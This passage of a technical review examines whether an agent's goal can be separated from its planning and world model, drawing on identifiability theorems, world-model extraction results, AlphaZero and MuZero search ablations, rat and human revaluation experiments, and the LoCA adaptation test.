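Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine an agent's goal and how well it plans. They were writing about humans, whose preferences an AI might try to learn from their choices, but the proof applies to anything that follows a policy, including a trained network.

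### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function from reward functions to policies, so it contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Even an observer who knows the agent's entire policy and how the environment works can't rule out any reward function, because each one fits $\pi$ when paired with the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

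We can build three fitting pairs directly from the policy. Let $R_\pi$ pay 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Then

$$p_g(R_\pi)\;=\;(-p_g)(-R_\pi)\;=\;p_\pi(0)\;=\;\pi.$$

The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Paired with $R_\pi$, it is perfectly rational, since no policy could collect more of that reward. The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it produces the same policy when paired with $-R_\pi$. The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ ignores its reward, so that reward can be zero.

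Suppose the policy in the five-cell corridor is to step left in every cell. The table shows what each agent does now and what it would do if someone replaced the reward.

| Planner | Present reward | Action now | Action if only steps right pay 1 | Action if only steps left pay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for left, 0 for right | Left | Right | Left |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for left, 0 for right | Left | Left | Right |
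| Indifferent | 0 for both | Left | Left | Left |

The agents behave identically until someone replaces the reward. One replacement may not be enough to tell all three apart. For example, rewarding steps to the right distinguishes the greedy agent from the other two, which both keep walking left.

When too many hypotheses fit the evidence, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Given any fitting pair, a program can produce $\pi$ by running $p$ on $R$, so $\pi$ is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Given $\pi$, a short instruction to return it for every reward produces the indifferent pair. Therefore

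$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of small pieces of code. The indifferent pair is always within a few lines of the simplest explanation, and so are the other two. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

A chess program is far shorter when written as a search routine with a scoring rule than as a list of its moves in every possible position. This doesn't show that the program is trying to win, because the indifferent pair can be just as short. Its planner can contain the whole chess program as its way of computing $\pi$ and ignore the reward it receives from outside. Preferring short descriptions therefore favors a program that searches, but it doesn't determine which part of that program to call the goal.

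The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gives any chosen pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. Their evidence is qualitative. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human planning would have to include such details. The conjecture is less secure for artificial agents, whose mistakes might be easier to describe.

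Observers can resolve the ambiguity by making assumptions that they can't derive from behaviour, such as that the agent is close to rational. Developers of a trained network also know which reward they used in training. They therefore know what shaped the policy, but not whether the finished network contains a separate goal that they could replace. In the corridor, the planner and the Q-learner behaved alike until someone cut the left payoff, so separability has to be tested by intervention. The theorem would hold whether every trained network had a separable goal or none did. It also concerns observers who see only behaviour, whereas researchers can often read and edit a network's weights.

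### What a world model can leave out

Even an agent with a replaceable reward and a working search needs a world model that covers the new goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can omit without harming the original task. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$ to produce a new guess:

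$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\ s'\sim p}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with a function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same answers from either model, even if one model is wrong about where actions lead.

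Suppose a hall has two one-way doors. The left door leads to a red room and the right door to a blue room. From either room, one more step leads to the exit, which pays 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, each room is worth 1 and the hall is worth 0.9. Now take a model that merges the rooms by predicting that each door leads to the red or the blue room with equal probability. Its value for the left door is

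$$0.9\left(\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1\right)=0.9,$$

which is exactly right, as is its value for the right door. The model gives correct answers for every function that assigns the two rooms the same value. A network with limited capacity would do well to learn it and use the saved capacity for something else.

Now someone changes the reward so that entering a red room gives 5, while the exit still gives 1. The left door is worth $5+0.9=5.9$ and the right door is still worth 0.9. The merged model gives both doors $\tfrac12(5.9)+\tfrac12(0.9)=3.4$. The search works and the new reward is in place, but the agent has no basis for choosing a door. If it chooses at random, it gets 3.4 on average, 2.5 less than an agent trained for red rooms. More search won't help, because the model no longer records which door leads to which room, and the agent would have to try the doors to find out.

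A model that has to serve more policies and functions can leave out less. Grimm and colleagues show that $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

dimensions of the transition model undetermined, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a full transition model has 360 free numbers. Four policies and 5 functions leave up to 200 dimensions undetermined, and 4 policies and 10 functions leave none.

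This principle shows that a model trained only to predict values for one task can discard information it doesn't need for those predictions, but it doesn't show that any particular network has done so. A network might keep the colour of a room because colour helped it recognize where it was, or because nothing in training caused it to discard that information. Researchers have to measure this in each system. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's learned model was less accurate for policies further from the one that had collected its data.

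### Agents that can pursue many goals

Training on many goals should have the opposite effect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a rich enough set of goals, one can recover an accurate world model from its policy, even if nobody built one into the agent.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem is only a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state. Their own theorem is about predictions of what follows each action.

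They assume a world with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as an input and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. An observer who can query the policy can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

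$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 for an optimal agent at depth 101. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the bound is 0.22 at the same depth and 0.022 at depth 10,001. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore carry accurate information about the world if its goals are long enough. A competent agent may still know little about rare events, because the bound permits an error that is large compared with a very small probability.

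The proof infers the environment's transition probabilities by treating the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the agent pushes it. We give the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent must commit to one of these with its first action, for instance by stepping left for "at most" or right for "more than". When $r=6$, the door opens more than 6 times with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent steps right. When $r=7$, it opens at most 7 times with probability 0.62, so the agent steps left. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the probability is about 0.7. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the margin of error. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition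 model.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the bound's $1/\sqrt n$ rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

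Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomize. For agents that randomize, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent could flip a coin between the two sides of every bet and still achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success without knowing which side was more likely. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure with a limit on its average failure, which is closer to how people measure real agents.

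The agent must still be competent. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent falls far enough short of the best possible performance on every goal in a set, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour is close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann found that different combinations of goals and planning can explain the same behaviour, and this result adds beliefs as a third unknown. An agent that keeps walking to the wrong exit may want the wrong thing, plan badly or be mistaken about where the exits are.

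The theorem starts with an agent whose goal someone can switch within a broad family and concludes that the agent's policy encodes knowledge of the world. This direction matters for separability because the converse, that an agent with this knowledge can be given any goal, doesn't follow. Richens and colleagues make clear that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem does support part of Millidge's argument about the resources required, because an agent prepared for a wide range of goals must learn how its world works. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained on many goals would competently pursue one outside its training family.

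### Agents trained for a single goal

The theorem does not cover an agent trained for one goal. The proof extracts information by changing the goal and observing how the agent's choices change, and a single-goal agent has no goal input to change. Such an agent may also be optimal without having the knowledge, like the corridor agent that had never visited cell 5. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent's goals all concern the next step, even an optimal policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

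In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out how much a single-goal policy reveals about its environment. In a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. If we start by treating all transition probabilities as equally likely, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in $m^n$, which is exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information. This holds for any non-constant reward over states.

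With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The same world has $20\times5\times19=1{,}900$ free transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about one bit for every 41 of them, far too little to plan for an arbitrary new goal. But this figure includes only the information visible in an optimal agent's actions, and the network that produces those actions may store much more.

An agent's knowledge of how its world behaves could be stored in its Q-values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when someone who knows an agent's Q-values, policy and reward function can work out how its world behaves. For each possible next state $s'$, let $M(s')=R(s')+\gamma V(s')$ be the reward for entering that state plus its discounted value. In a deterministic world, $Q(s,a)$ equals $M(s')$ for the state that the action leads to, so one can look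 for that state by comparing $Q(s,a)$ with each state's $M(s')$.

In the example with the two rooms, this fails when only the exit gives a reward. Both rooms have $M=0+0.9\times1=0.9$, and the stored value of the left door is also 0.9, so the door could lead to either room. If entering the red room gave a reward of 0.01, the red room's $M$ and the left door's value would both be 0.91, so the door would have to lead to the red room. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic world, almost every reward function avoids such ties, so a single goal is usually enough. But the values have to be accurate. With a gap of 0.01, errors of 0.005 can make recovery impossible. The rewards people write also often create ties, since a reward for reaching one place gives the same value to all states that are equally far from it.

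Recovery is harder when an action can lead to several states. The action's Q-value is then an average over those states, so one goal gives only one equation for many unknown probabilities. In general, recovery then requires as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues also show that for any number of states from four up, some worlds can't be identified from a single goal, even given the values for every policy and every discount factor.

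Their experiments needed far fewer goals than the general theorems require. They trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to bring the fingertip to four positions. They then fitted a world model to the agents' Q-values and trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies were nearly optimal at reaching a more distant position, a given pair of joint angles, or a given pair of joint velocities, although the original rewards depended only on fingertip position. The Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.00012 for the extracted model. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also contained more accurate world models.

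A frozen Reacher agent would still fail the separability test, because its Q-values are estimates for the four training goals. But Letcher and colleagues retargeted it using only computation, with no new data from the environment. A goal can therefore be inseparable from the Q-values an agent acts on, even though the knowledge needed for other goals can be recovered from those values. The result applies only to agents that learn Q-values and see the full state of their environment, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the extraction in very large finite worlds.

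## Experiments that take the search away

Researchers can measure how much planning ability a network's weights hold by training an agent with search and then making it act without search. AlphaZero suits this experiment because its network learns by imitating its search.

### How a search trains a network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its training loop comes from an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes a position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf p, v)=f_\theta(s)$, where the vector $\mathbf p$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ estimates who will win.

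Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that grows a tree of possible moves and spends more simulations on the promising ones. Each simulation walks down the tree, always taking the move with the largest

$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, $P$ is the probability the network assigned to the move, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have taken it so far. The search tries moves with high $P$ early, but their bonus $U$ shrinks with every visit, so the evaluations matter more as the search goes on. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

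The visit counts at the end of the search become a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$, which are usually much better than $\mathbf p$. The program picks its move from them, plays the game to the end against itself and records the winner, $z$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes $v$ a better prediction of the winner, the middle term makes $\mathbf p$ more like $\boldsymbol\pi$, and the last discourages large weights.

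Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search of 1,600 simulations visits them 320, 1,200 and 80 times. The network's new targets are each move's share of the visits: 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The search found that the second move leads to better positions than the network predicted, so training raises that move's probability. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a higher probability on the second move and can use its simulations to look further ahead. This produces better targets, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero's strongest version trained this way on 29 million games in 40 days.

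This is amortized planning with the first of Amos's two losses, which trains a network to copy known solutions, except that here the solver improves along with the network. The objective enters through the rules that decide who won. It then shapes $v$, the searches that use $v$, and finally $\mathbf p$.

The same design works for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needs its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

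### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with earlier Go programs. They also entered its raw network, which played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. They measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.

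AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The raw network, without search, rated 3,055, just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the Elo formula, the raw network should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which ran its own search on 176 graphics processors, and about one game in 200,000 against AlphaGo Zero with search. The network alone could therefore compete with a professional-level program, but AlphaGo Zero's large lead over every earlier system came from search.

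Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made the same comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, with 400 simulations per move and with none. Two later studies add systems with very different amounts of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a network trained on limited hardware, and *CHSM8* (2026) tested ChessLFM, another recent chess model.

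| System | Source | Network's move choice alone | With search | Gain | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Silver and colleagues | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Ruoss and colleagues | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | Ruoss and colleagues | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| Limited-hardware chess network | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches |
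| ChessLFM | *CHSM8* | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 | 30 times the time per move |

Ratings can be compared only within the same source. The gains also depend on how long each program searched, so we can't use the table to determine whether Go needs search more than chess does. In the limited-hardware study, the returns from more search had diminished by the end, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

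The middle column understates what the networks have learned, because it uses only their move probabilities. Ruoss and colleagues also had AlphaZero and Leela choose moves with their value outputs, by evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the move with the best result. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1,777 to 1,992 and Leela's from 2,292 to 2,418. This method looks one move ahead, so it falls between no search and a full search.

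### Chess without a tree search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess player without having it search or play games. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds to make each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken 8,864 days on one machine. A transformer (the type of network used in language models) with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

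The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against bots. They suggest that humans resign lost positions while bots play on, that the two pools' ratings may not be comparable, and that bots punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. In a tournament among programs, the transformer rated 2,299, while its teacher, Stockfish, rated 2,711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

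Some of the network's failures come from the way the training data recorded the objective. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues entered a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it would take, so the data didn't favor mate in three over mate in five. Because the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans, and it sometimes drew or even lost a won game. A planner that searched to the end of the game could count the moves. To reduce the problem, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win, so the player that earned the Lichess ratings had occasional help from a search. The network also couldn't detect when a position had occurred before, so they added a check for draws by repetition.

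Later networks play better without search and need less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. They designed its attention mechanism around the geometry of the chessboard. When it played its most probable move, it achieved a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a fifty-sixth of the computation. Its rating rose to 2,466 when it chose moves by its value output.

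Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve a released Leela network of this design for play without search. They pointed out that imitating a search is not quite the right training for this, because the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search, and the training games contain positions that a searching player reaches rather than those the network will reach alone. They had the network play itself without search and rewarded it for winning. After about 2,000 training steps, their best version had gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. That estimate may be slightly too high because they picked this version from many.

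Their tests of the original network on positions with a forced checkmate show where a single evaluation falls short. They counted an attempt as a success only if every move the network made kept the mate available.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Little of the decline comes from longer mates giving the network more chances to make a mistake. If it played every move in five-move mates as accurately as it plays a mate in one, it would still solve 99.7% of them. The network must be less accurate at choosing moves when the mate is further away, which is where a search that works through the moves should help most.

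The playing strength of these networks in human terms is uncertain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same Leela network, without search, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer the word "master", because most of the evidence comes from fast online games and nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. Ratings also vary with the opponents. *CHSM8* reports a rating of 2,505 for the 270-million-parameter transformer in games against Stockfish, about 200 points above its rating in the original tournament. The Go result dates from 2017, so it may greatly understate how well a modern Go network could play without search.

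### Search during training and search afterwards

Removing the search from a finished agent shows how much the search helps it act, but not how much it helped the agent learn. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these contributions in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They studied MuZero, which follows AlphaZero's method but plans with a learned model instead of the rules. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

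| Full search for training targets | Full search for actions during training | Search when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (one step only) | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No (one step only) | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search had therefore passed into the weights by the end of training. Search gave the network better moves to imitate and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from. Searching at test time helped only a little on most tasks, but it was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

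*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, had reported a similar contrast. In Atari, MuZero played well using its policy alone, and the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search, although its searches during training took about a tenth of a second.

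Hamrick and colleagues then replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of how likely the policy is to choose it. Performance collapsed, even when the agent planned with the real simulator, which predicts the consequences of actions perfectly. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead in every direction and moving to the position with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without any search. They attribute this to errors in the value function for actions that the policy rarely takes. Normally the policy keeps the search away from these actions. The search in a hybrid system may therefore work well only near the behaviour that its network already makes likely.

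They also moved agents trained on a small version of Pac-Man to unfamiliar mazes. Searching with an accurate simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes. The goal was the same and only the layout had changed, but planning at decision time couldn't make up for a policy and value function that didn't fit the new mazes.

### The exchange rate between training and search

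*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in AlphaZero agents that played Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved copies of them throughout training, and tested a selection of these on a 9×9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. Agents trained with ten times as much compute needed about one fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same playing strength. This trade-off held down to searches of a single position, where the agent relied on its network alone.

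Jones had expected search to be much the cheaper way to buy strength, because it has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But an agent pays for training once and for search at every move. If its training costs $T$ and its searches over its lifetime cost $S$, the exchange changes the total from $T+S$ to $10T+S/15$. This saves compute when

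$$S>\tfrac{15}{14}\times 9T\approx 9.6\,T,$$

so the extra training pays off only if the agent would otherwise spend nearly ten times its original training compute on search. A network that had to start over for each objective would need that much use under every one of them.

The rate may differ in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew considerably more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex experiments, possibly because the games or the networks differed.

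### Removing a search without changing the goal

All of these studies test agents on the goal they were trained for. A raw network's score measures how much competence at that goal its weights contain, and the improvement from adding search measures how much a given amount of planning still contributes. The separability test in the corridor instead replaced the objective and left the rest of the agent unchanged.

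Two networks could have the same rating without search but differ in how hard they are to retarget. One might rely on learned associations between board patterns and good moves, while the other might be a mesa-optimizer with an editable representation of winning. Removing the external search leaves any search inside the network in place, and Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks look ahead to future moves.

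Like the Q-learner in the corridor, AlphaGo Zero's raw network acts without using a written objective, but some of its knowledge could still serve other goals. For example, recognizing that a group of stones is in danger would help a player who wanted to lose as much as one who wanted to save the group.

Miłosz and colleagues came closest to changing the goal when they trained a copy of their Leela network only on chess puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest improvement in their study, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. A network can therefore lose some of its old competence when it is retrained for a new task, even one that draws on much of the same knowledge. Because the training changed the weights, the experiment does not establish whether the original network's goal was separable.

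## Experiments that change the reward after training

The separability test requires changing the reward after training. Psychologists have run such experiments on animals since the 1930s. Their designs became the basis for a test of AI agents, and some of their disputes about what the results mean apply to that test too.

### Revaluation in rats and people

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day. The third group made many wrong turns until then, but almost immediately afterwards it made about as few as the group that had always found food. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (Hauri, Buttaroni et al., 2026) describes such a rat as acting as though it has a full map the instant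 a reward appears. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the knowledge does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it.

Critics replied that even without food, reaching the end of the maze brought some reward, since the experimenter then took the rat out. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that keep learning, points out that establishing latent learning requires both rapid improvement after a reward appears and a matched comparison group without the earlier experience. The rats that found food from the first day are close to such a group, and their errors fell only gradually.

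If the rats learned something useful, it may not have been a map they could plan with. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning with the successor representation, the stored record of expected future visits. A rat could build this record by wandering without food, then combine it with the food's value to get new values for every junction at once.

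In a 1981 study by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the pellets unpleasant by following them with an injection that caused nausea. When the lever came back, pressing it produced no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn from new presses that pressing led to something bad. They still pressed less than rats for which the nausea had followed a different food. Their pressing therefore depended on how much they currently valued the pellets.

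Adams reported in 1982 that practice could remove this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets adjusted to the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The overtrained rats behaved like the Q-learner in the corridor, whose stored values stayed the same after the payoff changed. Many psychologists took this as evidence that repetition moves control from planning to habit. But the effect of overtraining has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits, so the amount of practice probably doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

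Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) used a two-step task to study planning and habit in the same person. The participant first picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second-stage screen about 70% of the time, and to the other symbol's screen the rest of the time. The participant then makes a second choice that may win money, and the chances of winning drift during the experiment.

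Trials with an unusual transition distinguish planning from repeating rewarded actions. Suppose symbol A leads to the screen that usually follows B, and the participant wins. A participant who repeats rewarded actions will pick A again, while one who plans will pick B, because B more reliably leads back to the screen where the win occurred. Daw and colleagues found that participants' choices mixed the two patterns.

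Later work questioned whether the task can separate planning from habit. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner without a world model can reproduce a planner's pattern of choices if it remembers enough about recent events. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that clearer instructions made people's choices look almost entirely like planning, so some of the apparent habit may have come from people who planned with a mistaken idea of the task. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* similarly argues that an ordinary value-learning rule applied to a successor representation can produce flexible choices that look like planning.

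Ida Momennejad and colleagues found a way to distinguish a successor representation from a world model by comparing two kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one such task. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they say which starting picture they prefer.

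Suppose the first sequence is A, B, C and ends in a reward of 10, and the second is X, Y, Z and ends in a reward of 1. If the rewards swap, a stored record that A leads to C is still accurate, and combining it with C's new reward gives A the correct value of 1. If the final pictures swap instead, B now leads to Z. The participant never sees A again, so the stored record still connects A with C and gives A the outdated value of 10. A planner with a one-step world model would work out that A leads to B and B leads to Z, and would get both cases right.

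People did better with swapped rewards than with swapped transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that Momennejad and colleagues described this limitation as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". So an agent may adjust immediately to a change in reward and still depend on predictions tied to its old behaviour. A good test for AI agents should use a change that exposes this dependence.

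### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits at opposite ends. A one-way boundary surrounds the first exit, so an agent that crosses it can't get back out, and the episode ends at that exit. The experiment has three phases.

| Phase | First exit pays | Second exit pays | Where training episodes start |
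|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the boundary around the first exit |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In Phase 1 the agent should learn to head for the first exit from nearly everywhere. In Phase 2 it sees that this exit now gives a reward of only 1, but it sees nothing else and is not told that the task has changed. An agent that plans with a world model should be able to combine the new reward with what it already knows about the rest of the environment. It should now head for the second exit when it is outside the boundary, even though it hasn't tried that route again.

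The original version scored agents in Phase 3 by their regret, the amount of training they needed before they reliably reached the better exit. If an agent reached it in half of its test episodes during the first 2,000 steps and in all of them afterwards, its regret would be about 1,000. In a small grid, a planner that recomputed the value of every state after every step had a regret of 0, even when van Seijen and colleagues slowed its learning or filled its observations with irrelevant information. Q-learning and Sarsa, two similar methods that have no world model, had regrets of 39,520 and 14,920.

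Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) changed the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They objected that training in Phase 3 lets an agent see the whole environment again, so good exploration or perception can reduce its regret without any planning. Instead, they measured the agent's average reward in Phase 2, with learning switched off and test episodes starting throughout the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best possible reward in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it fails Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. They kept Phase 3 to check whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

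### Three planners, one success

Wan and colleagues first tried three simple planners that stored their knowledge in tables. All three learned a world model and used it to update a table of state values $V$. The basic update was

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ are the learned predictions of reward and next state. The first planner applied this update to a randomly chosen state at each time step, and the second applied it to the state the agent was in. The third chose states at random, like the first, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one.

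All three planners learned Phase 1 equally well, but only the first adapted in Phase 2. The other two collected less reward than Sarsa, which does not plan. Sarsa kept going to the first exit and collected 1, while those two planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

A longer corridor of seven cells shows how this happens. The first exit is in cell 1, the second is in cell 7, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cell 2 is inside the one-way boundary, so an agent there can only step into cell 1. After Phase 1, cell 2 is worth 4. In Phase 2, the planner that updates only its current state corrects that value to 1, but it never visits cells 3 to 6, so their values do not change.

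| Cell | Stored value | Planner's move | Correct value | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.60 | Right | 1.46 | Right |
| 4 | 3.24 | Left | 1.62 | Right |
| 5 | 2.92 | Left | 1.80 | Right |
| 6 | 2.62 | Left | 2.00 | Right |

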